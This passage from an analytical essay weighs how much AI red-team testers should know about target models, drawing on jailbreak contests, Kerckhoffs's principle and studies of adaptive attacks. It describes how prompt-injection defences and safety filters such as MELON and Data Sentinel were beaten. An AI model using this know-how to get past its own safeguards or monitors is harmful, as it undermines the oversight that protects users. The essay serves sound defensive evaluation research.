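That conclusion is sound for the large differences, but the number of participants is a poor measure of effort or skill. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weakest model, received 19,600 attempts, while Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest, received 12,000. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of all activity, so the results depend heavily on which models a few dozen people chose to attack. Uneven effort could easily explain the gap in attack success rate between Claude Sonnet 4.5 (1.0%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (1.3%). It is unlikely to explain the whole gap between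 Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%) and Opus 4.5 (0.5%), especially as the ranking looked broadly similar when the organisers reran a selection of successful attacks on every model.

A random default affects only which model participants start with, because they could switch whenever they liked. An organiser who mainly wants a fair ranking could go further and give every participant the same number of attempts on each model, in random order. This would lead to fewer discoveries, because the best attackers could no longer spend a whole evening on the one model that interests them.

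Neither contest had a comparison group of attackers who saw the real names, so the results don't measure how much bias the code names prevented. The case for code names therefore rests on the plausible idea that people care about brands.

Code names also do not make the entries alike. Dziemian and colleagues asked some companies to switch off the filters they normally use with their models, and turned off extended reasoning on all but three models. This makes the comparison fairer, but customers use the products with the filters on.

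### Results without a name

Gray Swan named 15 of the 22 models when it published the results of the 2025 challenge. The other seven stayed anonymous at their makers' request. These seven models account for 31% of the attack attempts and 34% of the successful ones. Their attack success rates range from 2.99% to 4.64%, in the middle of the table.

Because those seven rows don't name the models, outsiders can't repeat the attacks on "Model Spica", or check whether its maker fixed the flaws before selling it. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* lists eight companies whose models took part, and the 15 named models come from only six of them. At least one of the seven unnamed models must therefore come from Google DeepMind and at least one from Amazon, but the results don't show which.

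Gray Swan gives the full set of attacks to the developers that co-sponsored the contest, and they can use it to fix their models and test the next ones. So an anonymous entry still helps make a model safer, even though customers can't use the result to choose between products.

The argument about biased effort doesn't justify this lasting secrecy. Attackers can't be swayed by a name they learn after the contest closes, and Dziemian and colleagues named all 13 of their models. After scoring, hiding the name protects only the company's reputation and release plans. A company might refuse to enter an unreleased model unless its name is hidden, and finding a flaw before release may well be worth an anonymous row in a table. That justifies withholding the name only until the model's release, a deadline organisers could write into the agreement.

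Publishing the names doesn't open everything to inspection either. Dziemian and colleagues released their testing software and 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen, an open-weight model, but kept most of the other attacks from the public. Because the names are public, outsiders can still run their own attacks on the other models.

### DEF CON 2024: a named model and its documentation

Attackers who see only a code name also can't read up on the target. At DEF CON in August 2024, AI Village took the opposite approach. Participants knew they were attacking OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, with a filter called WildGuard. They also received a model card, a document that describes what a model is for and how well it should perform. In its announcement, AI Village promised to publish every report, appeal, input and response immediately after the event, without the six-month delay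 of 2023.

The organisers asked for flaws, which they defined as behaviour that violates the model card. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) points out that nobody can show that a system violates its purpose unless that purpose is public. The 495 participants filed 200 reports and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 on offer. The larger awards of $500 required evidence that the model failed systematically, so a single successful jailbreak was not enough.

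Colin Shea-Blymyer, who won the prize for the best single submission, described the experience for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Shea-Blymyer began with an ordinary jailbreak, then realised that the real target was the model card. The card listed broad abilities and did not mention legal advice, so Shea-Blymyer asked OLMo about laws that don't exist, and OLMo summarised them. After Shea-Blymyer collected 20 such prompts, the developers added a warning about professional advice to the card.

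An attacker using an unlabelled chat window could have found the same behaviour, but would have had no model card to compare it with. McGregor and colleagues report that another of the developer's documents already ruled out legal advice, but the participants had not received it. Part of the winning flaw was therefore a discrepancy between two documents, which fuller disclosure might have exposed before anyone sent a prompt.

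AI Village came to prefer the newer format. Its *Generative Red Team 3*, which introduces the 2025 event, reports that the 2023 contest did not uncover unknown flaws, whereas participants in 2024 discovered new kinds of failure. Whether the models were named cannot fully explain the difference. CSET (2024) notes that the 2023 event rewarded one-off prompts against several models, while participants in 2024 were asked for statistical evidence about one. The 2023 participants also worked through set challenges, which left less room to find unexpected flaws. Since the 2024 event had only one target, it could not rank models.

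Organisers could keep some of both advantages by handing out a model card with the name removed, although a detailed card might identify the model. Even in 2024, participants knew the name of the filter, WildGuard, but not how it worked in this system. While judging the reports, the organisers discovered that their version was more permissive than they had expected. When it detected a harmful request, it passed the request back to OLMo with an added instruction to refuse, rather than inserting a fixed refusal, and this made jailbreaks easier. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that these details might have helped participants to evaluate the filter.

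## The case for telling attackers everything

At DEF CON in 2024, participants knew the target's name and purpose but not how its filter behaved. Many security researchers would have told them everything about the system, including the filter's behavior. This approach comes from cryptography, where designers judge a cipher by how well it resists attackers who know exactly how it works.

### A cipher the enemy may capture

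The linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), set six requirements for a cipher that a whole army could use in wartime. The second, which became Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not depend on secrecy, so that it can fall into enemy hands without doing harm. Kerckhoffs meant the secrecy of equipment such as code books, tables and machines. The correspondents still share a secret key, a short piece of information that they can change when they like.

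The reason was practical. If many officers carry a code book, the enemy may capture one in any battle. An army that relies on a secret system can therefore trust only its most senior commanders with it.

Kerckhoffs also required that the cipher be unbreakable in practice, which some experts of the time thought too strict. They argued that battlefield orders matter for only three or four hours, so a cipher that takes that long to break is good enough. Kerckhoffs answered that some messages stay sensitive for longer, such as those from a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it. Besides, once the enemy has broken one message, they can immediately read every other message in the same key. Jailbreaks pose a similar problem because an attacker may need a week to find one, but anyone who copies it can use it in seconds.

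In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), the mathematician Claude Shannon turned the principle into a formal assumption that the enemy knows the system and lacks only the key. Shannon expected the objection that real codebreakers often don't know the system, and replied that the assumption is "pessimistic and hence safe", and realistic in the long run because enemies eventually find out.

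Shannon also pointed out that a secret design can count as part of the key. Suppose a codebreaker knows that a message uses one of three types of cipher, but not which. If each type has the same number of keys, hiding the type only triples the number of possibilities. By comparison, a cipher that swaps each letter for another has 26!, or about 4 × 10²⁶, possible keys. Similarly, an attacker who knows that a code name stands for one of 22 models has only 22 possibilities to consider.

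### Why an unclaimed prize proves little

Companies that sell encryption sometimes publish a scrambled message and offer a prize to anyone who can read it. If nobody does, they advertise the product as secure. Schneier (1998) argued in *The Fallacy of Cracking Contests* that such a result means very little. In the mid-1980s the inventors of a cipher called FEAL held such a contest, and nobody won. Cryptographers later broke FEAL in several ways, and they agree that it was badly flawed.

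Schneier lists six other secret designs, including the cipher that protected DVDs, that researchers broke within months of learning how they worked. Some had been widely used for years. Few researchers had looked for flaws while the designs were secret, because working out a hidden design is slow and tedious.

A failed attack is stronger evidence against a serious flaw when the attackers know the target's design. Suppose that Larch, the imaginary bank's assistant, has a 50% chance of having a serious flaw. If the flaw exists, attackers who know nothing about the design have a 10% chance of finding it, and attackers who know everything have an 80% chance. With a prior probability *p* of a flaw and a chance *d* of finding it, the probability that a flaw remains after a failed attack is *p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*). That probability falls from 50% to 47% if the uninformed attackers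 fail, and to 17% if the informed attackers fail.

When attackers know little about the target, their failures are weaker evidence of its safety, but a successful attack still reveals a real flaw. Unlike FEAL's contest, AI contests nearly always have a winner. The argument about cracking contests therefore applies to AI mainly when an organiser presents a low success rate as proof of safety.

Publishing the design does not solve the other two problems Schneier raises. The first is that nobody knows how much skilled work went into a contest, since ten people may all have tried the same thing. The second is that the prizes are too small. At $125 an hour, $10,000 pays a competent analyst for two weeks. If nobody competent has examined a target, fully disclosing its design does not make it more trustworthy.

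Schneier's own company avoided some of these faults in its contest for the cipher Twofish. It published the complete design and promised $10,000 for the best critical analysis of any kind. AI Village's 2024 event took a similar approach, paying for documented flaws instead of for completing set tasks.

### From ciphers to image classifiers

Machine-learning researchers learned a similar lesson from adversarial examples. These are inputs, usually pictures, that have been changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier give the wrong label. Attackers find the changes using the gradient, which measures how each small change to the picture would affect the classifier's error. They change the picture slightly in the direction that increases the error most, recalculate the gradient and repeat.

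*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading conference had accepted that year. Their inventors all claimed that the defences worked even against attackers with full access. Seven of the defences relied on making the gradient useless, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and the seventh partly.

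Some defences run a picture *x* through a cleaning step *g* before passing it to the classifier *f*. If attackers can't calculate a gradient through *g*, the usual attack fails. But cleaning barely changes the picture, so *g*(*x*) ≈ *x*, and an attacker who knows this can use the gradient of *f* at the cleaned picture instead. The inventors of one such defence, PixelDefend, reported that the classifier labelled 46% of pictures correctly under attack. Attacking with the substitute gradient cut that to 9%.

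Another defence resized and padded each picture at random, so that an attack tuned to one version would fail on the next. Its inventors' strongest attack left accuracy at 32.8%. They considered an attack that covered more of the random choices but dismissed it as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random choices, which reduced accuracy to zero.

In both cases, the attackers found the attack because they knew the design. A tester who ran only standard attacks would have seen them fail and concluded that the defence was strong. Athalye and colleagues therefore want testers to build an adaptive attack after the defence is complete, which they compare to scoring a program on a test set.

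Supporters of held-out targets use the same comparison, but they worry about attackers overfitting to the target. Testing whether an attack works on many models therefore requires a target the attackers haven't seen. An adaptive attack tests whether a defence works, and it comes last so that the defenders haven't seen it and can't overfit to it.

Athalye and colleagues think a convincing test should at least tell attackers the model's architecture and training method and let them query it, but they accept that a defender might keep the weights secret. They also note that one of the broken defences, which rebuilds pictures from small patches, might be stronger against attackers who don't know exactly how it rebuilds them.

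Two years later, nearly all new defences came with results from adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen of these defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* and broke or weakened every one. They used existing techniques, in simpler attacks than the inventors had tried.

Disclosure is not enough, because testers also need skill and motivation. Inventors know their own defences better than anyone, yet they missed the attacks that broke them. Tramèr and colleagues found that inventors often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without working out how to adapt it to the new one. Inventors also have little reason to want their own defence to fail.

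Image classifiers remain hard to defend. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that the few defences that survive adaptive attacks have serious limits. Training a classifier on adversarial examples helps, for instance, but it becomes impractical for large models and makes them less accurate on ordinary pictures.

### Twelve defences for language models

The best evidence on language models comes from the October 2025 study in which Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences. Developers had mostly tested these defences against fixed lists of old attacks, or against general-purpose attack programs that took no account of the defence.

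Nasr and colleagues considered attackers at three levels of access, from white-box access down to seeing only the model's text. They assumed that all of them had plenty of computing power, and used four kinds of attack:

- Gradient attacks calculated promising changes to the wording, much as attacks on image classifiers do.
- Reinforcement learning trained a language model to write attacks by rewarding it for those that came closest to working.
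- Search programs had a language model rewrite the most promising earlier attempts, up to 800 times per task.
- More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes across 40 challenges.

They didn't try every attack on every defence, but chose those they thought most likely to work. These are the highlights of the automated results, with success rates per task:

| How the defence works | Defences | Success of adaptive attacks |
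|---|---|---|
| Adds instructions or markers to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | 95% to 99% |
| Trains the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Uses a separate filter to flag attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 90% to 94% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
| Checks the model using something hidden from attackers | Data Sentinel, MELON | Over 80% for Data Sentinel, 95% for MELON |

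The figures for the filters, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching come from tests with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the figure for MELON from tests with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Some of these defences had looked excellent against fixed attacks. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported that a standard set of prompt injections succeeded 2% of the time, and the search program raised that to 96%.

The results were less dramatic with GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model. The search program succeeded on 75% of tasks when the model had no added defence, 47% with Spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would raise these rates too.

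### Knowledge or effort

Supporters of full disclosure often cite this study, but its attackers knew more about the defences than earlier attackers did and tried much harder. Only the results for MELON separate the effect of knowledge from the effect of effort.

MELON protects an AI agent against prompt injection by running it a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent still takes the same actions, they probably came from instructions planted in the material it was reading, so MELON flags an attack. On Llama 3.3 70B, a fixed attack succeeded on 23% of tasks. The search program succeeded on 76% when given no information about MELON, and on 95% when given the full paper and code.

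Of the 72-point rise, 53 points came from searching harder and 19 from knowing the defence. But knowing the defence cut the share of tasks where the attack failed from 24% to 5%, which matters a great deal for judging whether MELON can stop a determined attacker. These results cover one defence on one model, and the split might differ elsewhere.

Other results in the study also suggest that most of the rise in success came from greater effort. Against GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, the fixed attack never succeeded, while the search program succeeded on 75% of tasks. There was no added defence to know about, so greater effort explains the whole rise. The reinforcement-learning attacker received the methods section of each paper before it started, but it still did badly against Data Sentinel at first and improved only after several rounds of practice.

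The filters are harder to judge. After each attempt, the search program received the filter's decision (flagged or not) and its confidence score. Most outsiders would not see that score, and Nasr and colleagues don't report how well the program would have done without it.

Participants in the human contest saw code names for the models, and nobody told them that a defence might be in place. But they could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, and together they beat every challenge. At least one person succeeded on each of the 29 combinations of model, defence and task that both humans and the search program attempted. The program succeeded on 69% of them, and the best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded on 75%.

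The most successful attackers in the study were the ones who had been told the least. They had the advantage of numbers, since hundreds of people trying independently will find attacks that one program misses. Nasr and colleagues still advise companies to give human testers the details of every defence. The advice is sensible, but their evidence for it is mainly the last 19 points against MELON. Their results much more strongly support the conclusion that a fixed list of old attacks is a poor test of a defence.

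### Weights are not a key

Applying Kerckhoffs's principle to a language model requires deciding what counts as the key. Gantmann and Akhawe point out in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* that people often forget another of Kerckhoffs's requirements, that correspondents must be able to change the key. Although companies guard a model's weights closely, the weights are in this respect more like the captured code book than the key. If a thief copies them, the developer can train a new model at great expense, but the thief still has a working copy of the old one.

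On a strict reading, a model should be safe even if attackers have its weights. No ordinary safeguard meets that standard, because anyone with the weights can run the model without its filters or retrain it to stop refusing. A bank that tested Larch this way would only confirm what it already knew, that a thief could misuse the model.

Most supporters of disclosure want attackers to know how the system prompt and filters work, but treat theft of the weights as a separate problem. This limit is reasonable because a filter's design is much harder to keep secret than the weights. Dozens of employees and contractors may know the design, and every customer can learn something about it by watching what the filter blocks.

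A defence can also include a secret that works like a cipher key. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the text being checked, and flags the text as an attack if the model fails. The developer could change the word every day, in line with Kerckhoffs's view that keys should be easy to change. But the successful attacks misdirected the model on its main task while leaving it able to repeat the word, so a new word would probably not have stopped them. Attackers can often get past a language model's defence without the key, which isn't possible with a good cipher.

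### Defences that fail the test but still help

If informed attackers with large budgets can break almost everything, a test that uses them may not distinguish a useful defence from a worthless one. For example, when human attackers targeted Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, the MELON defence reduced the share of submissions that succeeded from 11.1% to 0.4%, or from about one in 9 to about one in 250. MELON still failed by a worst-case standard, because someone eventually beat it.

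MELON didn't help every model. With GPT-5 on a low reasoning setting, the attack success rate was 1.9% without MELON and 2.4% with it. These rates also depend on who the attackers were and how much they had practised, but they show that a defence can fail in the worst case and still stop most attacks.

Athalye and colleagues argue that slowing an attack down doesn't make a defence more robust. If two defences are equally easy to break, the one that takes ten seconds is no stronger than the one that takes one. Nasr and colleagues don't consider a defence secure if an attacker can beat it with a day on a cluster of rented processors. This standard makes sense when attackers can practise in private for as long as they like, but it makes less sense when each attempt goes through a company that can close their accounts. Whether evaluations should keep the target model secret therefore depends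 on what real attackers can do.

Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that filters have some practical value because they block unsophisticated attacks. They also found that the filters made the agent much worse at ordinary tasks. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent completed 74% of these tasks with no defence but only 39% with PIGuard. A test that reported only the success rate of attacks would not show this drop.

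Some designs can survive full disclosure. In one family of defences, the agent plans all its actions before it reads any outside material, so planted text can't add a new action to the plan. Nasr and colleagues did not test these defences because their own attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios, however much the attacker knew. However, such an agent can't do jobs in which the next step depends on what it reads. An assistant that must open an email to find out what its user wants done would struggle. Still, these designs show that AI systems can meet Kerckhoffs's standard for at least some tasks.

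### What outside auditors need

The argument for disclosure also applies to audits, in which outsiders check an AI system for a wide range of risks. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors with only black-box access will miss too much. They can write attacks by hand or try attacks developed on other models, but they can't follow gradients, retrain the model to uncover hidden abilities, or test a filter separately from the model behind it.

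Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, meaning documents, training data and the results of the company's own tests. For red teams this may be more valuable than the weights, because any attacker can use a description of how a filter works. Weights make gradient attacks possible, but Nasr and colleagues found these unreliable on language models and used them against only one defence, RPO. The gradient attacks succeeded 96% of the time against RPO, slightly less than reinforcement learning, which doesn't need gradients and reached 98%.

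*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum an auditor should have. Black-box access lets the auditor test the system as it would actually behave. This position is compatible with telling attackers everything, because a bank that gave testers Larch's weights and documents would still need them to attack the finished product with its filter running.

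AI companies have begun to give some testers much more than black-box access. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested the filters on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic gave them versions of the models with full, partial and no protection, so that they could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to each added layer. It also gave them the design of the safeguards, a record of known weaknesses, and the filters' scores during testing.

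The testers found several universal jailbreaks, which work on many harmful requests. One exposed a weakness so basic that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of patching the flaw. Anthropic concluded that deeper access helps testers make more sophisticated discoveries because they can concentrate on likely weak points "rather than searching blindly".

OpenAI gave UK AISI similar access to GPT-5 and to ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the access included versions of the models that do not refuse requests and the written reasoning of the program that monitors for misuse. AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities. It says that in-depth access from both companies, including details of their safeguards, improved its evaluations.

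CAISI found two further flaws in ChatGPT Agent that an attacker could have combined with a known method of hijacking agents to take over a user's session. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI's engineers at first thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. Like the inventors of the image defences, the engineers knew the most about their own system but still underestimated an attack on it.

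These reports are encouraging, but they don't describe experiments. Neither company says what the same testers would have found with an ordinary account. The testers were also unusually skilled and worked with the companies for months, and either fact could explain much of their success.

Kerckhoffs's principle concerns what a designer should assume the enemy knows, so a company can follow it by briefing a few trusted testers, without publishing anything. Companies worry that whatever they tell testers will reach real attackers. To reduce that risk, Casper and colleagues suggest contracts, secure rooms, and software that lets auditors run any test they like on a model without being able to copy its weights. They call the last of these de facto white-box access.

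Telling testers how a filter works is also less dangerous than switching it off for them. The description can leak, but a capable model without its safeguards can do damage during the test itself. In August 2026, after incidents during outside cybersecurity tests, OpenAI announced a review of how it handles testers' requests for internet access or weaker safeguards.

Companies give this kind of access voluntarily and can withdraw it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving AISI access beforehand. UK officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies. AISI may still find flaws when it gets the model, but it missed the period before launch when Anthropic could have changed the safeguards, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest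 Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

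## The case for giving attackers what real ones would know

A red team that knows everything about a system can test how the system would fare against an equally informed attacker. Few real attackers know that much, though some have access that an ordinary test doesn't provide. Some testers therefore give the red team the same knowledge and access as the attackers in their threat model, and reject any general rule about secrecy.

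If red-team attackers know what real ones would know, their success rate is easier to interpret because it estimates a risk the company faces. But the organiser has to work out who the real attackers will be, and that differs from one system to the next.

### Four threats

Someone who wants a chatbot's help with a crime usually chooses a product by name. They can read its documentation, look up other people's jailbreaks, open an account and try as often as the company lets them, but they can't read the filter's code. To copy this threat, the organiser of a test would name the product, leave its filters on and give testers ordinary accounts. Hiding the name would withhold something every customer knows, and explaining the filter would give testers information that hardly any customer has.

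An attacker who plants a prompt injection, by contrast, doesn't know which model will read it, but can buy access to the popular ones and practise on them. Kahn's examples are hidden text on a scam website and images posted to a forum.

Suppose that half of the agents visiting a page use model A, 30% use model B and 20% use model C. An injection tuned to A works 40% of the time on A, 5% on B and never on C, so it hijacks 21.5% of all visitors. A general injection that works 15% of the time on every model hijacks only 15%, so the attacker will prefer the tuned one. A test on a single held-out target would therefore miss much of the danger to users of A. A more realistic test would let testers practise on several well-known models, run each finished injection on all of them, and weight the results by how many people use each model.

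If anyone can download a model's weights, attackers also control the software around it. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model, Beam, and a program called Mirror that runs it as an agent. Mirror includes a short policy against following instructions in the material Beam reads. People who download Beam can run it without Mirror and its policy, write their own standing instructions, or compress the model to run on cheaper machines. Reflection tested some of these changes. The full model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests, and two compressed versions did so for 88.5% and 89.7%. Hostile standing instructions seemed to weaken Beam's refusals more than compression did.

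A thief who steals a closed model's weights can also run the model without its filters, so testers should attack it that way. Finding out how easily someone could steal the weights requires a separate test of the company's computer security.

An unreleased internal model faces at least two threats that call for opposite test designs. Outsiders may not know that the model exists, but they can plant instructions in software or documents that the company's agents read. An employee who wants to misuse the model may know its name, its filters and how the company monitors it. The company could run one test in which attackers know almost nothing about the model and another in which they know a great deal, but the average of the two success rates would not describe either threat. If the company plans to sell the model next month, it should also test against attackers who know what customers will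 know, including the model's name.

### What a secret costs an attacker

A secret design may be worth having even if it only delays attackers, who may need time, skill or a bribe to learn it. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, by contrast, a secret design counts as worthless protection because the enemy may learn it.

*Gaming Security by Obscurity* (2011), by the computer scientist Dusko Pavlovic, argues that a system could gain some security from a design that makes attacks hard to invent. Shannon's theory of secrecy assumed an enemy who knows the system and has unlimited computing power. Modern cryptographers dropped the assumption of unlimited computing power, and they accept ciphers that someone could break in principle but not with any realistic amount of computing. Pavlovic pointed out that they still assume attackers will find any practical attack that exists, even though inventing one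 takes thought and programming, which are also limited.

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, provides a rough measure of that effort. Under its current manual, *CEM:2022* (2022), evaluators score an attack on five factors: time, expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity for access, and equipment. Higher scores mean a more demanding attack.

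Information that anyone can find on the internet scores 0. Information that the developer shares with other organisations under a non-disclosure agreement scores 3, information confined to particular teams scores 7, and information known to only a few individuals scores 11. An attack with a total of up to 9 is within reach of a "Basic" attacker. The higher bands are "Enhanced-Basic" (10 to 13), "Moderate" (14 to 19), "High" (20 to 24) and "Beyond High" (25 or more).

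Suppose Larch, an imaginary bank's assistant, has a filter to stop it from revealing account details. A reasonably skilled person who knows how the filter works needs two weeks to get account details past it, while someone who doesn't know needs a little under a month.

| Factor | Filter's design is public | Attacker obtains the secret design | Attacker manages without the design |
|---|---|---|---|
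| Time | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Expertise | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Access to the product | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 9 (Basic) | 16 (Moderate) | 11 (Enhanced-Basic) |

Common Criteria evaluators recognise that attackers can substitute one factor for another, and they count the combination with the lower score. If the attacker has to steal the design, secrecy adds 7 points, which brings the total to 16 and lifts the attack from Basic to Moderate. If the attacker can experiment for a month instead, the total is 11, so secrecy adds only 2 points. If experimenting took six weeks, the total without the design would be 20, because both time and access would score higher, and evaluators would count the theft at 16 instead.

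The difference could decide whether a product passes. A product evaluated for resistance to Enhanced-Basic attackers fails if an 11-point attack breaks it, but not if only a 16-point attack does.

The manual warns that the values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for other technologies. They would need adjusting for chatbots. According to Kahn, contestants on Gray Swan's Arena in 2024 often broke Chinese open models within minutes, while models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, though contestants usually broke them within about a day. Any attack that takes a day or less scores 0 for time, so the Common Criteria would rate all those models as about equally hard to break on this factor.

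The procedure may be more useful for AI than the numbers. For a product that claims to resist Enhanced-Basic attackers, evaluators use the design documents and part of the source code to look for flaws, then score how hard it would be for an attacker to do the same. Testers can therefore know more than real attackers without treating every flaw they find as an easy one.

### When secrecy cancels out

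Secrecy also slows down the people trying to fix the system. In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, the security engineer Ross Anderson examined this effect in the long debate over whether publishing a program's source code makes it safer. He concluded that, under certain assumptions, publishing the code helps attackers and defenders equally.

Anderson starts with a program that contains many flaws, some of which show up often and others hardly ever. Testers try inputs at random and repair each flaw they find. If flaw *i* shows up at a rate *E*ᵢ, the chance that it survives *t* tests is e^(−*E*ᵢ*t*). The common flaws disappear quickly and the rare ones remain. Adding up what is left gives the chance *E* that the next test causes a failure:

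*E* ≈ *K*/*t*

Here *K* depends on how good the program was to begin with. To halve the chance of failure, testers have to double the total amount of testing.

Suppose that hiding the source code makes each flaw λ times harder to find. If testers have the code and attackers don't, the attackers' chance of success falls to *K*/(λ*t*). But if the testers don't have it either, their testing is equivalent to only *t*/λ of testing with the code, and they leave more flaws behind. The two λs cancel, so the attackers' chance is *K*/*t* again, the same as if everyone had seen the code.

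The same reasoning applies to a system that is secret in the test but public in use. Secrecy reduces the testers' effective testing to *t*/λ but doesn't slow the attackers, so the attackers' chance of success is λ*K*/*t*. The last column of the table shows the effect if λ is 4. Anderson cites an estimate of λ between 3 and 5 for mature software.

| Testers | Attackers | Attackers' chance of success per attempt | Example |
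|---|---|---|---|
| Know the design | Know the design | *K*/*t* | 1 in 10,000 |
| Know the design | Don't know it | *K*/(λ*t*) | 1 in 40,000 |
| Don't know it | Don't know it | *K*/*t* | 1 in 10,000 |
| Don't know it | Know the design | λ*K*/*t* | 1 in 2,500 |

If the bank hides the filter's design from its red team, and a contractor later posts the design online, attackers will succeed four times as often as the red team did in its final attempts. The bank will have missed flaws it could have repaired and underestimated the risk from those that remain. If it briefs the red team and keeps the design secret from everyone else, it will overestimate the risk by a factor of four, which is a much less harmful mistake.

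This weakens the case for giving testers exactly what real attackers would know. Doing so gives the best estimate of what attackers will achieve, but testers who know more will find more flaws to fix. A company that wants both a good estimate and more fixes could brief its testers fully and adjust the estimate afterwards, as Common Criteria evaluators do.

Beam's prompt-injection tests come close to the last row of the table. Reflection AI planted one standard injection in the material the agent read and measured how often it worked with and without Mirror's policy. Adding the policy cut the attack success rate from 3.1% to 0.3% across 949 attempts in one set of tasks, and from 3.6% to zero across 560 in another. The injection was the same in both conditions, so nobody had written it with the policy in mind. But the report prints the policy in full, and attackers can now design injections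 to get around it. Reflection says the results don't measure robustness against attackers who adapt to the model or the policy.

A large enough crowd can make up for what its members don't know. Anderson gives the example of a company whose dozens of staff testers have the source code, while tens of thousands of volunteers try the product without it. Even if each flaw is 100 times harder for the volunteers to find, they soon do more effective testing than the staff. Similarly, a public contest with thousands of entrants could find more flaws than a few well-briefed auditors. But the entrants would have to try different things, and Schneier warned that people in cracking contests may not.

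Anderson's result also assumes that flaws are numerous and independent, that testers find them at random, and that developers fix each one immediately without adding new ones. Probably none of these assumptions holds for language models. One jailbreak technique can work on many harmful requests, and retraining a model to resist it can create new weaknesses.

Anderson describes what can happen when flaws are related. Banks had protected cash-machine PINs with special processors for about 20 years without a published attack, mostly because few people outside the payment industry had paid the processors any attention. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.

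### How much each attempt teaches

The law professor Peter Swire tried to explain why military planners value secrecy while many computer-security experts distrust it. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises Swire's 2004 article, in which he asks how much a disclosure would help attackers and how much it would improve the defence.

Disclosure can help attackers a lot or a little, and the same is true of defenders, which gives four combinations. Supporters of open-source software assume that disclosure teaches attackers little and brings defenders useful criticism. An army assumes the reverse, because its enemies would learn a great deal and it can send improved orders to its own troops without telling anyone else. Disclosure can also help both sides a lot, as when companies share news of an attack, or help neither because everybody already has the information.

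Swire argued that secrecy protects a system best against a first attack, and much less when attackers can probe easily and learn from each attempt. A hidden trap may work on the first soldiers who reach it, but others will see what happened and walk around it. Firewalls, mass-market software and encryption all allow repeated attempts. A critic on the Full Disclosure mailing list objected that Swire hadn't proved this principle. It seems sound for chatbots, though, because attackers see a reply to every message.

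*Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) explains that Swire used the letter *L* for the amount an attacker learns from each attack. *L* differs greatly among the four threats. Someone misusing a chatbot sees each refusal and can change the wording at once. Someone who plants instructions in a web page may learn nothing unless an agent obeys them and, for instance, sends data to an address the attacker controls. Someone with the weights can learn as much as they like in private. An outsider attacking an internal model may get only one or two tries before the company notices.

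A test should match this feedback as well as what real attackers know at the start. If the bank is worried about injections in customers' emails, it could tell testers that the target is Larch and explain what Larch does, but withhold Larch's replies until they have committed to an attack. Showing them Larch's reasoning after every try would make the test unrealistically easy, unless real attackers could practise on a very similar assistant.

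### Tests of named products

Anthropic's public challenge of February 2025 resembled the first threat, misuse of a product that attackers can name. Participants attacked a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with new filters called Constitutional Classifiers, which were meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants had to get the model to answer a forbidden question to pass each of eight levels.

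According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 people took part in the challenge and held more than 300,000 chats in a week. Four teams passed all eight levels and shared $55,000. One team used a single universal jailbreak, another nearly did, and the other two needed several jailbreaks.

The filters could therefore be beaten, but few participants managed it. A success rate per chat would not be very informative, because most of the chats were presumably steps towards an attack rather than finished attempts. A company that wants to know how many outsiders could beat the filters would learn more from the number of teams that succeeded and how long they took.

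The challenge was also unrealistic in that Anthropic had invited participants to attack the system, and they averaged nearly 900 chats each. A customer who asked about chemical weapons all week would risk losing the account. The Common Criteria include this risk in their "opportunity" factor, since an attack that needs long access is more likely to be detected.

The prompt-injection contest that Gray Swan launched in October 2026 used more realistic targets than its earlier contests. Reflection AI, a sponsor, says that entrants attacked production agent harnesses, the software that runs a model and connects it to its tools. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, some models ran without their usual filters, so the new results should be closer to what a customer would experience.

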